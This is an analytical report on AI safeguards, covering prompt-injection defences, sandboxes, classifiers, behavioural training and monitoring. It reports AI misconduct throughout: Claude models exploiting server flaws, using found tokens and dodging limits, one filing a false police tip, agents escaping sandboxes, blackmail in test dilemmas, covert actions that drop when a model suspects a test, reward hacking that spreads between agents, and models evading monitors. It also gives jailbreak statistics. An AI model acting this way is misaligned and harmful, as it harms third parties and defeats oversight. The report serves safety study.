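A more ambitious design keeps the stranger's email from influencing the agent's plan at all. CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, splits the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program, such as "fetch today's messages, extract each question, draft an answer". The second extracts the information from the messages but has no tools to carry out instructions hidden in them.

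The interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every action. If an address came from a stranger's email, the interpreter can refuse to send private data to it. The Frontier Model Forum explains that this guarantee doesn't depend on an AI model recognising the attack, because the interpreter enforces the rules while the program runs.

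CaMeL's protections make an agent somewhat less capable. On AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. The design also handles some requests badly. If a user says "do whatever my accountant's email asks", the plan has to depend on the email, and somebody has to write a rule limiting that dependence. CaMeL also doesn't prevent a hostile email from distorting a summary of that email.

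### What Claude did on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed what can happen when agents have live internet access and weak limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
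- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts several of the cases. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map. In a statistics project, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and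 queried the database without paying the required fee.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. In the link-shortening case, an architectural limit on the fetch tool restricted what Claude could open but did not cover every route to a page. A persistent agent is likely to find the routes that the limit's designers missed.

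The false police tip had a different cause. On 18 July 2026, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated exercise. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

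Anthropic's written instructions barred the model from buying things, signing in or registering on a site, giving out personal details and sending anything that could cause damage. They did not bar it from filling in and sending an ordinary form. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change. Whatever the model's intent, the only safeguard against it contacting the police was this list of written prohibitions, which is an administrative safeguard.

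Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. A spam filter that Anthropic did not control had therefore kept the harm small.

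Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is isolation, an engineering control, rather than elimination, because the models can still operate websites and Anthropic intends to reconnect them. Anthropic also moved some public evaluations offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed computers with stronger containment.

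Anthropic also built filtering tools, which blocked all the disclosed cases in a test. This is weak evidence about future cases, because the developers already knew what they were looking for. Cutting the connection does not require Anthropic to predict the next unwanted action, but it makes the tests less realistic, since a copy of a website may not contain the broken tools and paywalls that set off the persistence.

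### When isolation fails

Isolation protects only if it is set up correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by one outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

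Finding these cases took a long time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as severe. Someone could have discovered the mistake with much less work by trying to open an outside web page from inside the simulation before the exercises began.

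In another case, the testers had deliberately left the internet connection open. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Enabling internet access was AISI's standard practice at the time, but it has since stopped doing so by default.

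Anthropic's evidence suggests that a properly built sandbox does better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it searched recent internal evaluations for escapes. Where it had used its own sandbox tools, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden resources. It found that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Sandboxes are still software and can have flaws, and an OpenAI agent did escape its training environment before that company's September pause.

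Anthropic has since added a second barrier, a classifier that checks for a model aggressively probing its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags either, the classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### How classifiers work, and how often they err

Many dangerous outputs are only text, and no permission setting can separate a harmful paragraph about chemistry from a harmless one, so developers use classifiers. One may check the user's question before the model answers, and another may check the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway.

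Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, for its Constitutional Classifiers. Its researchers write rules for which content is allowed and which is forbidden, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. An AI model then generates large numbers of example questions and answers of both kinds, in many styles and languages, and the classifiers learn from these.

Anthropic reported in a January 2025 paper and the accompanying announcement that it had tested the first version of its classifiers on 10,000 artificial attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that got a harmful answer out of the model from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic released a second version in January 2026.

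| | First version (2025) | Second version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human attempts to break it | Over 3,000 hours on an early prototype | Over 1,700 hours |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 0.05% of traffic |
| Extra computation | 23.7% | About 1% |

Two changes explain much of the improvement. First, the newer classifier reads the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. Second, Anthropic added an initial check that takes very little computation. It uses the model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway, and passes anything suspicious to the stronger classifier, which takes more computation. The initial check can be oversensitive because a false alarm uses only a little extra computation and the user never notices it.

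A 0.05% refusal rate means about 5,000 refusals per ten million ordinary requests, most of them presumably of harmless questions. A 4.4% attack success rate means that 440 of the 10,000 test attacks succeeded, and a determined attacker can try more than once. As with data filters, a stricter threshold lets fewer attacks through but refuses more harmless requests.

The attack figures cover the attacks that Anthropic thought to include. When it opened a demonstration of the first system to the public in February 2025, four of 339 participants got past it on all eight test questions. Testers of the second version found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and no single method that worked on most questions. This is a good record, but it covers a narrow group of subjects. The success of a chemical weapons filter is weak evidence of how well a filter for fraud or self-harm would work.

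Defences against prompt injection have been less reliable. In August 2025 Anthropic ran 123 test cases on a version of Claude that operates a web browser. Injected instructions succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% with them. That November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, which it called still a meaningful risk. The newer model faced a different and more adaptive set of attacks. The defences combined classifiers with changes to the model's training, so these figures don't show how much the classifiers contributed. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone and recommends limits outside the model that no text can override.

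### When a perfect filter is possible

Better engineering has lowered these error rates. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved a theorem that partly answers whether it could bring them to zero. They define a perfect guard as a program that blocks every forbidden output and allows every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite string of text, a perfect guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every possible output, whether it breaks the policy.

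The central idea of the proof is that an algorithm that always decides correctly can serve as a perfect guard. The converse also holds, because a perfect guard gives a correct verdict on every output.

Whether a perfect guard is possible depends on the policy. A guard can enforce a ban on a list of phrases without error, because a program can search any text for them. No guard can do the same for a ban on computer programs that would ever perform a harmful action. A program might calculate for a thousand years before performing one, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a calculation will finish. Every guard for such a policy misjudges infinitely many outputs, because if it misjudged only a finite number, a developer could make it perfect by adding a list of corrections. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many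 permitted outputs.

The theorem's "infinitely many" refers to possible strings, nearly all of which will never come up, and the theorem gives no minimum error rate. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that passes nothing forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of the permitted outputs as one likes. This guard is a long enough list of approved outputs, although no general method can draw up such lists for an undecidable policy.

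The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a model that stops at a maximum length. Such a model has a finite number of possible outputs, so a perfect guard exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. The proof gives no reason to think that Anthropic's 0.05% or 4.4% is close to the lowest achievable rate. It does rule out a general promise of perfection, and Amer and colleagues recommend that rules set a tolerated error rate for a given use and a given kind of attacker.

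Attackers matter because a filter with a low average error rate can still allow large losses. If a share α of uses come from attackers, an attacker succeeds with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. For example, suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success causes a loss of $10 million. The expected loss is at least $10 per use, however accurately the filter handles everyone else.

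### Compared with a machine guard

A permission limit is like a steel cover bolted over a blade. It blocks every hand, however careful or tired the worker is, and doesn't need to detect the hand first. A classifier is more like a camera that stops the machine when it detects a hand. It also works without the worker's help, but it will sometimes miss a hand and sometimes stop the machine for a glove.

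Amer and colleagues express this difference mathematically. Software that watches an agent's actions can enforce a policy perfectly if the policy is a fixed list of forbidden actions, and if the software sees every action and can stop each one in time. It doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. A block on submitting forms would have stopped the Philadelphia tip, whatever the model had written in it. It would also have blocked harmless searches on many sites, because search boxes are often forms.

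The two barriers also fail differently. A classifier's errors are scattered, so a developer can estimate their rate by running thousands of tests. A wrongly set permission fails every time until someone notices, as happened in the exercises where the models were supposed to be offline. Such a mistake is more dangerous if nobody checks for it, but it is also easier to find, because one attempt at a forbidden action reveals it.

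A fixed list can't prevent harm that comes from the content of an action it permits, such as writing malicious code to a file or sending a false message to an approved colleague. A chatbot's only action is to produce text, so a developer who wants to keep the chatbot but block its dangerous answers has to judge what the text says and accept some errors.

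## What kind of safeguard is training a model to behave well?

Behavioural training changes the model itself so that it declines to write dangerous answers, whereas classifiers check its inputs and outputs from outside. It is the hardest safeguard to place in the hierarchy, because it could reasonably be called inherently safe design, a guard or an administrative safeguard. Which one fits depends on how a trained model behaves in situations that its training did not cover, and experiments show that this varies between models and between kinds of misbehaviour.

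### How the training works

After pretraining, a model only continues text. If someone asks it how to pick a lock, it may reply with instructions, a joke or another question, depending on what usually follows such text. Developers then train it further, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it example conversations and adjust its parameters to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, people or another AI model score them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. Anthropic bases part of this training on what it calls a constitution, a document describing how its model Claude should act and why.

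The model's behaviour depends on the quality of the examples and scores used to train it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that human judges make mistakes and disagree, and that training for their approval can teach a model to flatter users instead of telling them the truth. Developers also can't write an example for every situation, so they rely on the model to generalise, or apply what it has learned to cases it has never seen.

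### The case for inherently safe design

If the hazard is a behaviour, training might remove it. Suppose a model tends to blackmail people who plan to shut it down. If training removes that tendency, the hazard no longer exists, so the training counts as elimination by the rule used here. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) describes a school of thought in which all safety should work this way, with good behaviour built into the model instead of depending on outside constraints.

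In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith's (2025) standard for success is that the model's motivations should prevent it from going rogue even when it has a real chance of getting away with it. A model that met this standard would be safe even where nobody had built a barrier, which is the appeal of inherently safe design.

It is hard to know whether a model meets this standard. Anyone can see that a workshop has no solvent tank, but a developer knows only how the model behaved in the developer's tests. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

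### The case for a guard

If the hazard is a capability, such as knowing how to make a nerve agent, refusal training doesn't remove it. The knowledge stays in the model's parameters, as it does after most unlearning, but the model learns to refuse requests for it. Because refusal doesn't depend on the user's cooperation, it resembles an engineering control. Ziosi and colleagues use that term for methods that act on the model, including fine-tuning, and *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) lists alignment training among technical and engineering safeguards.

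Like other guards, training can be defeated. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. Unlike a machine guard, which a fitter can inspect separately from the machine, a trained refusal is spread through the same parameters as the knowledge it protects. *Modular Safety Guardrails* argues that a model's decisions can bypass any boundary that training creates, so if a robot's model misjudges a new situation, nothing else stops the arm from moving.

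### The case for an administrative safeguard

A trained model also resembles a worker who has learned the rules but may still break them. Developers explain the rules, show examples and reward compliance, much as an employer does. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) compares alignment to education, which can reduce crime but not end it, and warns that a capable enough system could learn to appear aligned when it is not.

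Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes two lines of defence. The first is to train an aligned model. The second, in case that fails, is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, the computer security term for someone with legitimate access who might abuse it.

The comparison with a worker has limits. A model doesn't get tired, and a developer can put it through the same situation 10,000 times, which no employer could do with a new recruit. But if one worker misunderstands a rule, colleagues may notice, whereas every copy of a model has the same misunderstandings and other weaknesses.

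### Ethical training that carried over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far Anthropic's training generalises. Their main tests were fictional dilemmas that gave a model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. In one, the model reads emails revealing that an employee is about to decommission it and is having an affair. In the other two, the unethical option was to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

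The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. With a dataset nearly three times as large, it fell to about 1%.

The researchers got the same improvement from a quite different and much smaller dataset, which had 3 million tokens, against about 85 million for the larger set of dilemmas. In these conversations the user faced the dilemma, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, with no tools to use and nothing to gain for itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

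The model trained on advice also did better overall on a separate, broader assessment than the models trained on dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training directly on a test can therefore hide a problem, because the score improves while most of the misbehaviour remains.

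Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures occurred because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When acting as an agent, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. It behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

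Evidence from smaller models supports this. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already knew how to measure these faults, which makes this the easier case.

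### Why Anthropic's later verdict is gloomier

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, who leads work at Anthropic on understanding what happens inside models, reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training generalises well, though their own first attempt did not. They also said their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded it. Lindsey was describing the wider experience of a company that had since investigated real incidents, including attacks on outside systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

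Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on the artificial dilemmas. Dilemmas about blackmail or sabotage don't obviously teach a model not to submit a false police report. A single incident can't show how often such gaps occur, but this is the kind of failure Lindsey's verdict would lead us to expect.

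### Less scheming, or better behaviour in tests

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). It describes an attempt to train AI systems not to scheme, which means secretly pursuing their own aims. The researchers measured covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. They taught two OpenAI models a short set of principles against such actions and trained them to reason about the principles before acting.

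The researchers then ran 26 sets of tests that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for the model o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training generalised strongly, reducing covert actions about thirtyfold, although a few serious failures remained.

The result is harder to interpret because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Schoen and colleagues altered the reasoning to strengthen or weaken that suspicion. Models took covert actions less often when they thought they were being evaluated and more often when they didn't, so the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

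A machine guard works equally well whether or not an inspector is present, but a worker may be more careful when one is watching. To the extent that a model behaves well because it believes it is being tested, its training works like an administrative safeguard, and test results overstate how well the training protects in ordinary use.

### Agents that copied a teammate's cheating

Other agents can also change how a model behaves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code just to satisfy them, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or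 by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of one another's code, and varied what the agents saw.

| What changed | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| The record contained a teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 4% | 94% |
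| The agent read that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 6% | 44% |
| A note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| The agent had seen an accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 32% | 70% |
| An honest teammate warned about the faulty test, with the cheat unmarked | 64% | 21% |

Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But the cheating did not always last, and all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem.

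Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label works as permission, much as people break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. Agents may instead have found a working method in the record and copied it. The audit note supports the first explanation, because it reduced copying even though agents could still see the method. The second is supported by the fact that some agents copied cheats that had been rejected. The model's parameters and the rule stayed the same throughout, and only the agent's surroundings changed.

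Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This doesn't establish that Anthropic's training is better in general. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Vaid's experiments also covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

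### Placing a model by its behaviour

These results suggest that a developer can place behavioural training in the hierarchy by keeping the model and the rule the same, changing the surroundings, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A steel cover over a blade protects just as well when the next machine has lost its cover, but GPT-5.6 Luna mostly stopped following the rule when a teammate broke it. For this kind of cheating, then, its training is an administrative safeguard. On the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5's training looks more like inherently safe design, because the model showed no tendency to cheat.

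That second placement needs much more evidence than the first, because one failure shows that a behaviour depends on circumstances, but no number of successes proves that it doesn't. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 84 trials, this stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3.5%, so a perfect score is compatible with one failure in roughly every 28 cases. The real uncertainty is larger, because the trials repeated a small set of problems and all tested the same temptation.

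A developer therefore can't assign one level to all behavioural training. The same model might have lost its tendency to blackmail, still have dangerous knowledge that it refuses to share, and follow rules about cheating only while its teammates do. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) treats the reliability of such training as an open question. Until tests in unfamiliar situations show how reliable the training is for a particular behaviour, the cautious choice is to treat it as an administrative control and keep barriers around the model. Reliability may also change with the next version, as it did with OpenAI's withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

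## What do monitoring, usage policies and user warnings add?

Monitoring, usage policies and user warnings work only if people act on them. An employee has to read an alert, a customer has to follow a policy, and a user has to heed a warning. These safeguards belong to the bottom two levels of the hierarchy, administrative controls and personal protective equipment (PPE). Monitoring can catch misuse that built-in barriers don't cover, if someone responds in time. The evidence for warnings is weaker, because people often believe a warning without changing what they do.

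### From a signal to a prevented harm

Monitoring prevents harm in four steps. A detector flags a conversation, a reviewer reads it, someone decides how to respond, and someone carries out the decision, for instance by closing the account or calling the police.

Detection has to use little compute because it covers every conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gets Claude to check its own conversations. After each reply, software adds a short instruction to assess how safe the conversation is. Claude reports any potential harm, whether it refused, a one-sentence reason and a priority score for human review. It has already processed the conversation, so the check takes only a few extra tokens.

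On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they exclude any misuse that both missed. But Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

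Even a 1% false-positive rate creates a lot of work. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are high-priority. The detector would flag 940 of those and about 100,000 harmless ones. At two minutes each, reading them all would take more than 400 people a full working day. Reviewers therefore depend on the priority score to decide what to read first.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a failure of automated alerts in hospitals. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

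AI companies try to reduce the load of human review in stages. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* assumes that a developer checks its own agents with automated monitors, software then filters and summarises what the monitors flag, and people audit a limited amount of the result. The automated stages can therefore screen out a serious case before any person sees it.

### What delay costs

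Suppose 1,000 people start using a model to plan a serious attack. The detector flags 94% of them, and reviewers read 80% of the flagged cases and judge 90% of those correctly. The company's action then stops the attack in 75% of the cases it reaches in time. If all this happened at once, it would prevent about half the attacks:

1,000 × 0.94 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 ≈ 508

Suppose that each day half of the remaining attackers get what they need from the model. If the company waits *t* days to act, it can stop only a fraction 0.5ᵗ of the attacks it could have stopped by acting immediately.

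| Time until the company acts | Attacks prevented if reviewers read 80% of flagged cases | If they read 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 508 | 254 |
| One hour | 493 | 247 |
| One day | 254 | 127 |
| Three days | 63 | 32 |

All of these numbers except the 94% are invented, but they show where improvement would help most. With a one-day delay and 80% of flagged cases read, a perfect detector would prevent only 16 more attacks. Cutting the delay to an hour would prevent 239 more.

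A late response can still prevent most of the harm from a fraud ring that uses the same account for months, but it does nothing about damage that an agent does in seconds, as with the false police tip.

Anthropic's response to an espionage campaign in 2025 fell between these extremes. Suspected state-sponsored attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and the model carried out most of the operation. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them, but a few of the intrusions had succeeded.

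Monitoring can also fail when a company decides how to respond to what it has flagged. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user whose conversations it had flagged for violence. It considered telling the police but decided that the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then disclosed the ban, and later said that the person had opened a second account. A lower threshold might have led OpenAI to contact the police, but it would also have meant reporting many people who would never have hurt anyone.

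### Seeing and stopping

Companies that build products on another company's model often have less power to intervene. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) reports a simulated study in which logs helped a company find out what had happened, but stopping a risky action required a gateway, software that intercepts the agent's commands before they run. Narrowing the agent's tasks also reduced failures but made the agent less useful.

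Human review can stop an action if it happens before the action is taken. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of proposed code changes among the company's blocking measures, separately from the monitoring done afterwards. When a change can't go live until someone approves it, a slow reviewer delays the work but doesn't allow the harm. The reviewer still has to notice the problem, and few companies would accept this delay for every action an agent takes.

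Privacy agreements can limit what the developer sees. Some businesses use Claude on condition that Anthropic keeps none of their conversations, which makes it hard to spot misuse spread over many innocent-looking requests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that Anthropic has begun testing a system to help these customers detect such misuse while their data stays in their own cloud. The system gives customers more responsibility, including for handling suspicions about their own staff.

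### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Most monitors read what a model writes, including its reasoning. Lindsey warns that this kind of monitoring may become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

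One alternative is to translate the model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model for this. The first turns a list of numbers representing the model's internal state into a written description, and the second predicts the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the predicted numbers are close to the originals, which encourages descriptions that contain information about the internal state.

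Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the method to find cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. A monitor that read only the model's words could not have found these cases. However, the training doesn't directly reward accurate or even understandable descriptions. A description could help the second copy reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a human reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

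In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity, but that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools can add a signal that other monitors lack, though a person or another program still has to act on it.

Better monitors also tempt developers to train models against them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes monitoring as nearly universal among the most advanced systems, though with varying rigour, and warns that using a monitor's output as a training signal can make the monitor less reliable. A model that loses reward each time it is flagged may learn to avoid being flagged while continuing the behaviour.

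### Usage policies, identity checks and bans

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. It is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime. It is mainly useful for enforcement, because it defines what reviewers and classifiers should look for and gives the company grounds for closing an account. It covers only the misuses its writers thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

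Identity checks make bans harder to evade. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a government-ID check for organisations that want to use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a banned customer could not simply register again with a new email address.

Developers can also use vetting to give trusted users more access. A question about how malware spreads could come from a hospital's security team or from someone planning to attack the hospital. A classifier that sees only the question has to treat both users the same. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) therefore proposes varying access by user, so that verified specialists get answers that others do not. The UK AI Security Institute counts less restricted access for vetted users as a type of safeguard. In February 2026 OpenAI started a programme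 of this kind for cybersecurity work.

The 2025 proposal does not specify how to verify people or which subjects to restrict, and both choices involve trade-offs. Employers and universities can vouch for their staff, but independent researchers may have nobody to vouch for them.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) suggests that models with more reliable behavioural training might need fewer access restrictions. This is reasonable in principle, but the experiments on cheating show that it is hard to establish that training is reliable in situations the developer hasn't tested.

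These rules don't apply to people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) accepts that developers who run a model as a central service can track how customers use it and cut them off. It argues that access rules stop working once comparable models are widely available, because anyone refused by one provider can use another model. A ban would then delay a determined attacker by little more than the time needed to switch.

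### What enforcement reports leave out

Developers publish accounts of the misuse they catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. Those responsible ranged from suspected state-sponsored groups to the operators of a network of fake dating apps. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024.

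These figures are weak evidence of how common misuse is. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical. It gives 40 pages to influence operations and four to scams and fraud, which reflects what its investigators thought worth explaining. OpenAI's networks are also hard to compare with Anthropic's cases, since a network could be a handful of accounts or a large organisation.

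A total number of bans would have a similar problem. A company that bans 200 offenders may have caught 80% of 250 or 10% of 2,000. A rise in bans could come from more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy. To estimate how much misuse a company misses, somebody has to look for it independently, for example by having testers imitate attackers and counting how many get caught.

Only one of Anthropic's cases involved its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. It was a case of illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Stronger safeguards might explain why there was only one, but Anthropic had also restricted access to Mythos Preview, and skilled attackers may have been harder to detect.

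The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as a key challenge for policymakers, and finds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about monitoring. Outside scrutiny could help. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents missed a set of transcripts, which the company discovered while assembling records to share with METR, the testing organisation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing measures of how well the company oversees its agents, and says it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and report incidents.

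### Do people act on labels?

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does not seem to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some participants saw a label saying an AI wrote it, some saw one saying a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the label had no significant effect on how much their opinions changed.

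Labels had more effect on news headlines. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an "AI-generated" label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Labels may affect headlines more than arguments because readers can judge an argument by its reasons but often have only the source to go on when judging a headline. The label also did some harm by making people doubt true headlines.

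A deepfake video can influence people even when they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed several hundred people a fabricated video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. A specific warning reduced the video's influence on their judgement of guilt, but many who believed the warning still relied on the video.

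### Medical disclaimers

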